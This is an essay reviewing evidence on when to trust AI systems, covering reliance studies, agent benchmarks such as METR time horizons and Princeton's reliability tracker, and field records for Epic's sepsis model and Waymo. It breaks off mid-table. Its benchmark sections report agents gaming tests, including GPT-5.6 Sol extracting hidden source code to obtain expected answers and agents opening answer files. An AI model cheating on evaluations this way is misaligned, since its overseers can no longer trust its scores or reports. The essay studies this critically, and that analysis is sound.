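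*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for groups of similar inputs on which people's prior expectations would lead them to rely on the AI wrongly. A language model then describes each group, and users learn the resulting rules in a training session before they start work. In tests on detecting objects in images and answering questions, the method could make people and AI more accurate together. For the bookkeeper, a rule might be to check every invoice that mixes labour with materials. She could learn a handful of such rules in an afternoon, but they would go out of date if the developer changed the agent.

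Knowing where the agent is weak still doesn't tell her whether she would do better. If the agent is right on 70% of subcontractors' invoices, she should overrule it only when she is more likely than that to be right herself. In *Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely the AI and the person each were to be right on a given case. For the person's estimate, they built an approximate model of how that person made decisions and calculated how well it would do on similar cases. They then tried three ways of using the estimates. Some displayed the estimates, while others only changed how the person received the AI's advice. In an experiment with 293 people, these methods led to more appropriate trust in the AI than showing its confidence alone.

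This comparison of the agent with the user on similar cases comes closest to what she needs in a disagreement, but it is hard to obtain because few people have a checked record of their own past decisions.

### Similar cases shown with the AI's past answers

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied explanations that show similar cases. Half of their 26 participants guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography, choosing from five options. Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with the AI's prediction and an explanation, while thinking aloud.

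For eight of the cases, the explanation used a bar chart or highlighted words to show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

| Accuracy | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
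| With AI and feature explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When participants saw similar cases, they did better than they or the AI did alone. The evidence that they improved on working alone is weak for income (p = 0.07) and slightly stronger for professions (p = 0.04), and Chen and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. Participants couldn't have got these results by copying the answer from the most similar case, which would have been right 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions.

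Because participants could see whether the AI had been right on the two similar cases, this explanation contained a very short track record. Chen and colleagues report how people decided after each kind of record. Adding up the two tasks gives the following:

| AI's record on the two similar cases | Decisions | AI right on the present case | AI's errors that participants avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
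| Both right | 126 | 93 | 9 of 33 |
| One right | 59 | 37 | 5 of 22 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 0 | 20 of 23 |

When the AI had been wrong on both similar cases, it was wrong again every time, and participants nearly always avoided its error. They avoided only a quarter of its other errors, about the same share as with feature explanations (16 of 78). When the AI was right, they did equally well with both kinds of explanation. Nearly all the advantage of showing similar cases therefore came from the 23 decisions in which the AI had been wrong on both.

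Participants in the income task were 71% accurate. They would have reached 75% by following a simple rule of accepting the AI's answer unless it had been wrong on both similar cases. Software could apply the same rule to an agent that acts alone, for example by holding an invoice for review if the agent got the two most similar past invoices wrong.

The resemblance between cases also seems to have helped. One participant rejected the AI's guess of "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did both similar biographies, which were of professors. A success rate alone would have given the participant reason to doubt the guess, but no reason to choose "professor" instead. Participants could also overrule both the AI and their own first answer after studying the examples.

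A good record on the two cases was much less informative. The AI was right on 74% of the cases that followed two successes, compared with 62.5% overall. Two cases are a very small sample. Even two successes out of two give a 95% Wilson interval with a lower bound of 34%.

The researchers also deliberately included many of the AI's errors. On ordinary test data, the AI was right 80.8% of the time on income and 75.4% on professions, so a warning would appear less often in normal use and be less useful. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and talking aloud may have made them read the examples more carefully than they would at work.

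Chen and colleagues suggest that similar cases are especially useful to people who know little about the task, because anyone can notice that the AI was wrong twice. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with similar cases. But people chosen for a low score on 16 cases would probably do better on a second attempt anyway, because some of them were unlucky on the first.

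The study also shows why the surveys of preferences are a poor guide to which format makes people more accurate. Eleven participants preferred feature explanations and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature explanations had been more accurate with similar cases.

### Similar cases shown without the AI's past answers

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, got a less encouraging result. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right about 7 of the 12 birds. One group saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI's suggestion, a third also saw the two most similar photographs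 from the training data, and a fourth also saw those similar photographs with highlights.

| Shown with the suggestion | Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | Abandoned a right answer when the AI was wrong | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 11% | 7.2 |
| Highlights | 33% | 16% | 4.1 |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 21% | 7.3 |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 50% | 27% | 5.5 |

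None of the explanations clearly improved results over the suggestion alone. People who saw similar photographs followed correct suggestions more often than people who saw only highlights, but they also abandoned more of their own correct answers. For the two groups with similar photographs combined, that increase over people who saw no explanation was between 1 and 25 percentage points (95% interval). Similar photographs seem to have made people follow the AI more often, without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

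The most likely reason this result differs from Chen and colleagues' is that Casolin and colleagues showed the similar photographs without labels. They left out both the AI's predictions and the correct answers because the highlights didn't contain this information. This made the comparison of explanation styles fairer, but it also removed the track record, so participants couldn't see that the AI had failed on similar birds.

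Without that information, similar cases can make a wrong answer more convincing. For all but two of the 12 photographs, both of the similar photographs showed the species that the AI had suggested. So when the AI was wrong, people usually saw two photographs of the wrong species that looked very like the bird they were trying to identify. In the second part of the experiment, participants guessed the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs matched its suggestion, participants who saw them guessed correctly about 34 percentage points more often than those who saw only highlights. Being better able to predict the AI's suggestion didn't help them see that it was wrong.

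An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin fits this account. According to Chen and colleagues, it found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature explanations, and it showed only examples that the model had predicted correctly. Users therefore could never see the model fail on a similar case.

Another possible reason for the disagreement is that Chen and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the predictions alone. In the bird experiment, advice alone raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, not much less than the 10 or 11 points that Chen and colleagues found with similar cases. But their participants improved little or not at all when they saw equally accurate predictions with feature explanations, so the predictions alone could account for the whole improvement with similar cases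 only if feature explanations cancelled the benefit of the advice. That remains possible, because the group shown highlights in the bird experiment also had the smallest gain, though the difference wasn't statistically clear.

The two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and use of thinking aloud. A better test would use the same similar cases for every group and vary only what each group saw. One group would see the cases alone, a second would also see the AI's past answers and the correct ones, and a third would see only the AI's success rate, such as "right on 4 of the 10 most similar cases". Neither study included a group that saw only the success rate, so they don't show whether users need to see the cases.

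The three timber invoices that the bookkeeper sees beside the agent's proposal are like the unlabelled birds, because they leave out what the agent had proposed for them. If the software kept the agent's original proposals along with her corrections, it could fairly easily display both. She would then see that the agent had proposed "materials" for the last two sheds and that she had changed both to assets.

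### Changing accuracy and explanation together

If a user has both a track record and an explanation, one may matter much more than the other. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both in a study with 286 usable responses. Participants marked 15 tweets as offensive or not, then judged the same tweets with the help of a classifier that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. No participants were shown similar tweets. Some saw no explanation, while others saw four highlighted words per tweet, either those that had most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random.

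The table shows participants' average trust on a questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more for trust than explanations do. Their full table supports this, but the biggest differences involve a classifier that was wrong about nearly everything and would never be sold. Without explanations, trust was 0.4 points lower for the 76% accurate classifier than for the 97% accurate one, and adding random highlights to the 76% classifier lowered trust by another 0.4 points. Participants also judged accuracy by watching the classifier label tweets that most people can assess for themselves, not by reading an accuracy figure.

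Participants who saw the influential words reported less trust than those who saw no explanation, yet when the 97% classifier was wrong, they abandoned the right answer more often (36% of the time, compared with 6%). But each person had only one chance to be misled by this classifier, and each group had only about 30 people. Papenmeier and colleagues also call their measure of behaviour ambiguous.

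In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 179 people judge four loan applications with predictions from the same model, which was right on two of them. One group read that the model was 96% accurate and the other that it was 63% accurate, but its true accuracy was 85%. Participants decided once before and once after seeing an explanation, which listed the important features, gave an if-then rule, or described changes to the application that would have led to a different prediction (a counterfactual explanation). None of the explanations showed past cases.

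Before the explanations, people who had read the 63% figure got 2.30 of the four loan decisions right on average, compared with 2.05 for people who had read the 96% figure. Chae and colleagues suggest that the higher figure made people trust the AI too readily. However, both groups agreed with the AI equally often, on about 3.3 of the four loans. The averages imply that the 96% group accepted 83% of the correct predictions and 81% of the wrong ones, while the 63% group accepted 90% and 75%. The lower figure may therefore have helped people choose which predictions to accept, perhaps by making them look more closely.

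The difference may also be mostly chance. Those who had read 96% formed three subgroups, which all had the same information at that point because the explanations came later. Two subgroups averaged 2.14 and 2.27 correct decisions, while the third, of 27 people, averaged 1.70. Without the third subgroup, the group's average rises to 2.21, close to the other group's 2.30.

With this many participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points, about the size of the effect in the speed-dating experiments. So the equal agreement doesn't show that people ignored the stated accuracy, either.

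After the explanations, the clearest improvement was among people who had read that the AI was 63% accurate and had seen counterfactuals. Their average rose from 2.39 correct decisions to 2.84. People who had read 63% and seen important features or rules also improved, by 0.32 and 0.13. Among people who had read 96%, counterfactuals raised the average by only 0.15, which could be chance. Chae and colleagues think people study explanations more carefully when they believe the AI is less reliable. If so, a modest accuracy figure could improve decisions by leading users to look again at the case itself. The experiment can't confirm this, because everyone saw an explanation before deciding again, and some of the gain may have come from the second look alone.

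Participants also found counterfactuals the least satisfying explanations. Similarly, many participants in Chen and colleagues' study preferred the kind of explanation that had helped them less.

### The belief that one's own case is unique

People sometimes discount an accuracy figure because it describes other people's cases. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human provider, and less willing to pay for it. They also responded less to differences in performance between automated providers than between human ones. A better record would therefore do less to persuade people to use an AI than to persuade them to use a doctor.

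Longoni and colleagues attribute this resistance to what they call uniqueness neglect, the worry that an AI will take less account of a person's characteristics and circumstances than a human would. The resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were choosing for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

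The worry is partly justified, because an overall rate can be a poor guide to an unusual case. But the same is true of human providers, whose records are averages over other people too. Someone who ignores an AI's record for this reason but accepts a surgeon's is inconsistent, unless she has reason to think the surgeon adapts better to unusual patients.

A record on similar cases seems like the natural answer. The experiment with personalised care suggests that people might accept one, but it tested a description of the service, not a success rate on similar cases. It also shows how easily a seller could abuse the idea, because if calling a system "personalised" is enough to overcome people's doubts, the seller can use that label without measuring how the system performs on any particular kind of case.

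Someone who thinks her case is special would do better to name the feature that sets it apart and ask whether that feature has affected the agent's success before. If she just insists that her case is like no other, no record can satisfy her, because she can always name another difference. If the bookkeeper believes that building firms are different, a breakdown showing a 90% success rate both for them and for everyone else would address her doubt, provided that it included enough building firms. It would give her a reason to believe the overall rate, though it wouldn't help her choose between invoices.

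Longoni and colleagues' findings suggest that a bookkeeper will be less resistant to an agent that keeps her employer's books, because she is choosing on her employer's behalf. But people also stopped objecting when AI only supported a human's decision, and an agent that posts entries by itself doesn't meet that condition.

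## What tests of AI agents measure and leave out

Most of the evidence so far concerns systems that advise a person. The tests described here involve agents that carry out whole tasks themselves. These tests measure only the agents' performance, not how well people decide when to rely on them.

### How testers produce a success rate

Testers start with a set of tasks. τ-bench, for example, contains requests that customers might make to an airline or an online shop, such as changing a flight. The testers put the model in a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives it instructions and tools and reports the result of each action. A scorer then decides whether the attempt succeeded. In τ-bench, the scorer compares the company's database after the attempt with the correct one, so an agent that promises a refund but never enters it fails. Since results vary between attempts, careful testers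 run each task several times.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes its testing process on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first use a small set of tasks to choose and adjust a scaffold, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs before METR calculates the result. The success rate therefore depends on the choice of scaffold, tasks and scoring rule as well as on the model.

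### Two agents with the same success rate

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a success rate leaves out four things a user needs to know. These are whether the agent gets the same result each time (consistency), whether it copes with small changes in its instructions and tools (robustness), whether a user can tell from its confidence that it has failed (predictability), and how much harm it does (safety).

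They measure the consistency of an agent's results with the formula

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose testers run each of 100 tasks ten times. An erratic agent succeeds in 8 of the 10 runs of every task. A steady agent always succeeds at 80 tasks and always fails at the other 20. Both have a success rate of 80%, but the erratic agent's consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 and the steady agent's is 1.

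As in the earlier comparison of two 90% agents, the bookkeeper can avoid giving the steady agent the kinds of work it fails at, but she can't tell which work to withhold from the erratic agent. This matters most when nobody reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures could be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

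The steady agent's advantage depends on her being able to recognise what its failures have in common, because her new invoices won't be identical to the ones in the test. She can get more reliable answers from the erratic agent, but not the steady one, by running it several times. If the erratic agent's errors are independent, the majority answer from five runs is right 94% of the time on a yes-or-no question. She would have to make those runs on a copy of the books, before anything is final.

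### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

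The table gives the range of scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 | Highest of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency of results | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Success when tools fail, relative to normal | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Success with changed data formats, relative to normal | 0.82 | 1.00 |
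| Success with reworded instructions, relative to normal | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration (1 = stated confidence matches success) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Chance that a success got higher confidence than a failure | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The consistency scores are easier to understand as the chance that two attempts at the same task end differently. Corrected for the small number of runs, this chance is about 8% for the most consistent agent and 28% for the least consistent. The most consistent agent has a success rate of 79%. If it were equally likely to fail at every task, the chance would be 33% rather than 8%, so most of its failures recur on the same tasks. This agent is closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, although Rabanser and colleagues describe consistency as low across all the models. It may be less consistent in practice, because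 the researchers used settings that reduce random variation where a model allowed it.

Consistency also has to be read alongside the success rate. The agent with the lowest success rate, 16.7%, has a consistency of 0.80, while one with a success rate of 50.3% has only 0.55. Part of this difference comes from the formula. An agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time can't score below 0.44, because it fails so often, whereas one that succeeds half the time can score 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to attempt a task, but some of the small models may just have failed more consistently.

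Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well but were more sensitive to wording. An agent with the lowest score for reworded instructions would succeed 61% of the time with a user's hasty version if it succeeded 80% of the time with the testers' wording. The bookkeeper therefore has reason to test an agent with instructions as she would type them.

The agents also rated their confidence after each task. These ratings match the overall success rate much better in recent models than in older ones, but they still don't reliably show which tasks failed. The agent with the highest success rate gave a successful task a higher rating than a failed one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such ratings would be little help to the bookkeeper in choosing which invoices to check.

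### Why the average leaves out safety

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score. They found that this score rose only slightly over 24 months, while success rates climbed steadily. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and most agents were already above 0.9 on it and had little room to improve, which makes the slow rise less damning. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability in three years, though they doubt progress will be that steady.

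They keep safety out of this average because an average would hide rare but serious harm. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would score almost perfectly, so they treat any decline in safety as a separate barrier to using the agent.

Their safety score still averages over harms of different sizes. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a broken rule and the average severity of the violations, which runs from 0.25 for minor harm to 1 for the worst. An agent that does minor harm on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that does the worst harm on 1%. The dashboard also shows frequency and severity separately, which is more useful. On τ-bench, the language model that judged the runs flagged charging or refunding the wrong amount more often than any other violation, which would matter to a bookkeeper even if the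 overall score were excellent.

### Success by length of task

Breaking down an agent's record by task length can change what people conclude from it. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, would take a skilled person who is new to the project. It then fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works.

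On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then the record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A headline could therefore have accurately said the model handled five-hour tasks or half-hour tasks, depending on the success rate used.

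If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, these two points determine the curve. The table shows the longest suitable task for several delegation thresholds, calculated from the curve. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper's threshold was 70% when a failure did no further harm and 90% when it cost her another 200.

| Chance of success the user needs | Longest suitable task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
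|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 70% | about 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |

The 70% and 90% figures come from the curve, not from METR, and the 90% figure is especially uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even the 50% horizon had a 95% interval of 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours.

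Task length also leaves much of the variation in an agent's success unexplained. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew what distinguished the tasks it always solved from those it always failed could delegate much better than one who knew only their length.

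### Three horizons for one model

Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon depended on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

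| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the run out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR (2026) considers none of these figures robust. The choice also affects the ranking, since Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is above the first figure and far below the last. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, which makes any estimate in that range unstable.

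Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who needs the work done, because an agent that copies the expected total from a hidden file hasn't reconciled the accounts. But it may underestimate how well the model would do where it couldn't cheat, since some of those runs might have succeeded honestly. Excluding the runs doesn't solve this problem, because when METR did so, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

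I would therefore want the rates of cheating and honest success reported together, because frequent cheating is a reason to check an agent's work more closely, whatever its time horizon. Both rates would be approximate, because reviewers can count only the cheating they detect, and METR thinks the instructions and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's account of the test, which used confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

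### What a leaderboard compares

A leaderboard can mislead if the agents on it used different scaffolds, also called harnesses. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers couldn't use. The same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness.

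The Standard score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models that used the same harness. The higher score may be more useful to someone buying a product that includes the same adapter. If the bookkeeper's accounting software runs Astra in its own scaffold, she can't judge from either score how well the software will do, and she needs a test of the software itself.

Changing the scaffold doesn't always matter this much. When METR moved its tests to new software, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes were well within the estimates' wide intervals. On a later set of tasks, the three models METR ran in both systems got very similar results.

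A scaffold can also have faults that make agents look worse or better than they are. Princeton's researchers found that theirs had made agents fail every GAIA task that came with an Excel spreadsheet, because it lacked a piece of software. An accountant reading those results might have concluded that the models couldn't handle spreadsheets. The same scaffold let agents open a file that contained the correct answers, and some agents found copies of the answers online. The researchers have since corrected these faults.

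### Tasks with the wrong answer

Faulty tasks can distort a record even when the scaffold works. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. If the benchmark had marked correct solutions to all 24 as wrong, a perfect agent would have scored only 52%.

Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the remaining 26 tasks with those on the full set. Success rates and calibration both improved. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it solves a task correctly and says it is confident. But removing the faulty tasks leaves a small test. An agent that solved 21 of the 26 would have a success rate of 81%, with a Wilson interval from 62% to 91%, and repeating the same tasks would do little to narrow that interval.

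In January 2026, METR revised its task set, removing 15 of the original 170 tasks, updating 53 and adding 73. It removed or updated tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or they were easy to cheat on. According to METR (2026), GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes because of the changes and random variation between runs, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Someone comparing GPT-5's new figure with another model's old one could mistake a change in the test for a difference between the models.

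### Work that is hard to score

Tests tend to use tasks that software can score. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, which depends on knowledge of the project and on dealing with other people. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software ran automatic checks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next set of results. The results cover longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The length of the software tasks that agents could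 complete meanwhile kept growing rapidly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. Such data reflect the messy working conditions that tests leave out, but employees choose which tasks to give an agent, so the results depend on their choices as well as the agent's ability. A bookkeeping test can easily check whether the final balances are correct. It is harder to score whether the agent was right to query an odd invoice before paying it, or whether its question would have annoyed a good supplier.

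### When the developer updates the agent

A track record describes one version of an agent in one configuration, so an update can make the record out of date even if the new version is better. Suppose the steady agent's new version solves 85 of the 100 tasks instead of 80, having gained ten and lost five. A user who had learned to delegate only the 80 tasks that the old version always solved would now see five of them fail.

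Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that its success rate doesn't show, and that even a small change to its instructions can change its behaviour. Princeton found that, on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. An updated agent's results also still vary by type of work. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, its success rate is 62.8% on one of the two benchmarks and 79.5% on the other.

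Independent testers can't always keep up with new models. After METR's May 2026 update, its page still listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both released in April. When METR revised its tasks in January, it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

The bookkeeper can do some of this testing herself. She could keep 40 past invoices with the correct entries and run the new version on a copy of the books before letting it post anything. Comparing the two versions invoice by invoice would show her which kinds of work had changed, even if the overall success rate stayed the same. Even if the new version got all 40 right, the Wilson interval for its success rate would extend down to 91%, so the test could miss a new fault that affected one invoice in twenty.

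## Records from systems in use in hospitals, on roads and in policing

A system in daily use may handle thousands of cases a week, so its record can reveal faults that a test on forty past invoices might miss. The cases also come from real work, which avoids some of the shifts between test and use described earlier. But they have no answer key, so someone has to find out what happened to each patient or car and decide what counts as a success. Of the systems described here, a sepsis warning model and police face recognition software leave the decision to a person, while Waymo's driverless taxis and Anthropic's coding agent carry out the work themselves.

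### Sepsis alerts and what doctors already suspected

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns staff about patients at risk. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

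Epic stated that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

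In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. The table shows how the model did on the patients' 38,455 hospital stays with an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
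|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were right, a positive predictive value of 12%. It classified 80% of all stays correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly, because sepsis is uncommon.

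Epic and the Michigan researchers identified sepsis differently. Epic used the hospital's billing codes, while the researchers used clinical signs and their timing. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers considered billing codes too imprecise to be meaningful to patients, though they didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

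Timing was probably just as important. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rose when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them. A later diagnosis then made it look as if the model had predicted the sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients' tests or treatment. A test on stored hospital records can thus credit a model with detecting what doctors already suspected. To find out whether its alerts would give staff new information, researchers have to compare the time of each alert with the time the staff acted.

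Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital would do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms, but it would also have caught less than the 33% of cases it did catch. The AUC would have been the same, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

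Epic also made a better argument, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and did not receive antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of them, which could be worthwhile if a response takes a nurse two minutes and a missed case can be fatal. It would be less worthwhile if staff began to ignore the alerts.

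Other hospitals got very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

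Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

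| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time, Epic's own AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 held up reasonably well, and the new version did better than the old one at all four sites. But a hospital still can't predict its own results from the published range. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because so few of its patients had sepsis. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases and would have caught fewer at MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

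The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as cases the model missed would lower the share it caught from 60% to 42%.

Evaluators also choose whether to count patients or individual scores. When they count patients, an alert is right if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. A nurse who gets an alert may care more about the next few hours, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when counting patients and 0.62 when counting scores. The first figure may be more relevant to a doctor drawing up a watch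 list, and the second to someone deciding whether to run to a bedside.

According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. Their staff can't use a good result for version 2 to judge the alerts they receive. Wong and colleagues' study also wasn't designed to test whether the new version saves lives.

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

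Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, although a car can send a remote worker a request for information about a confusing situation. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison of their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
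|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

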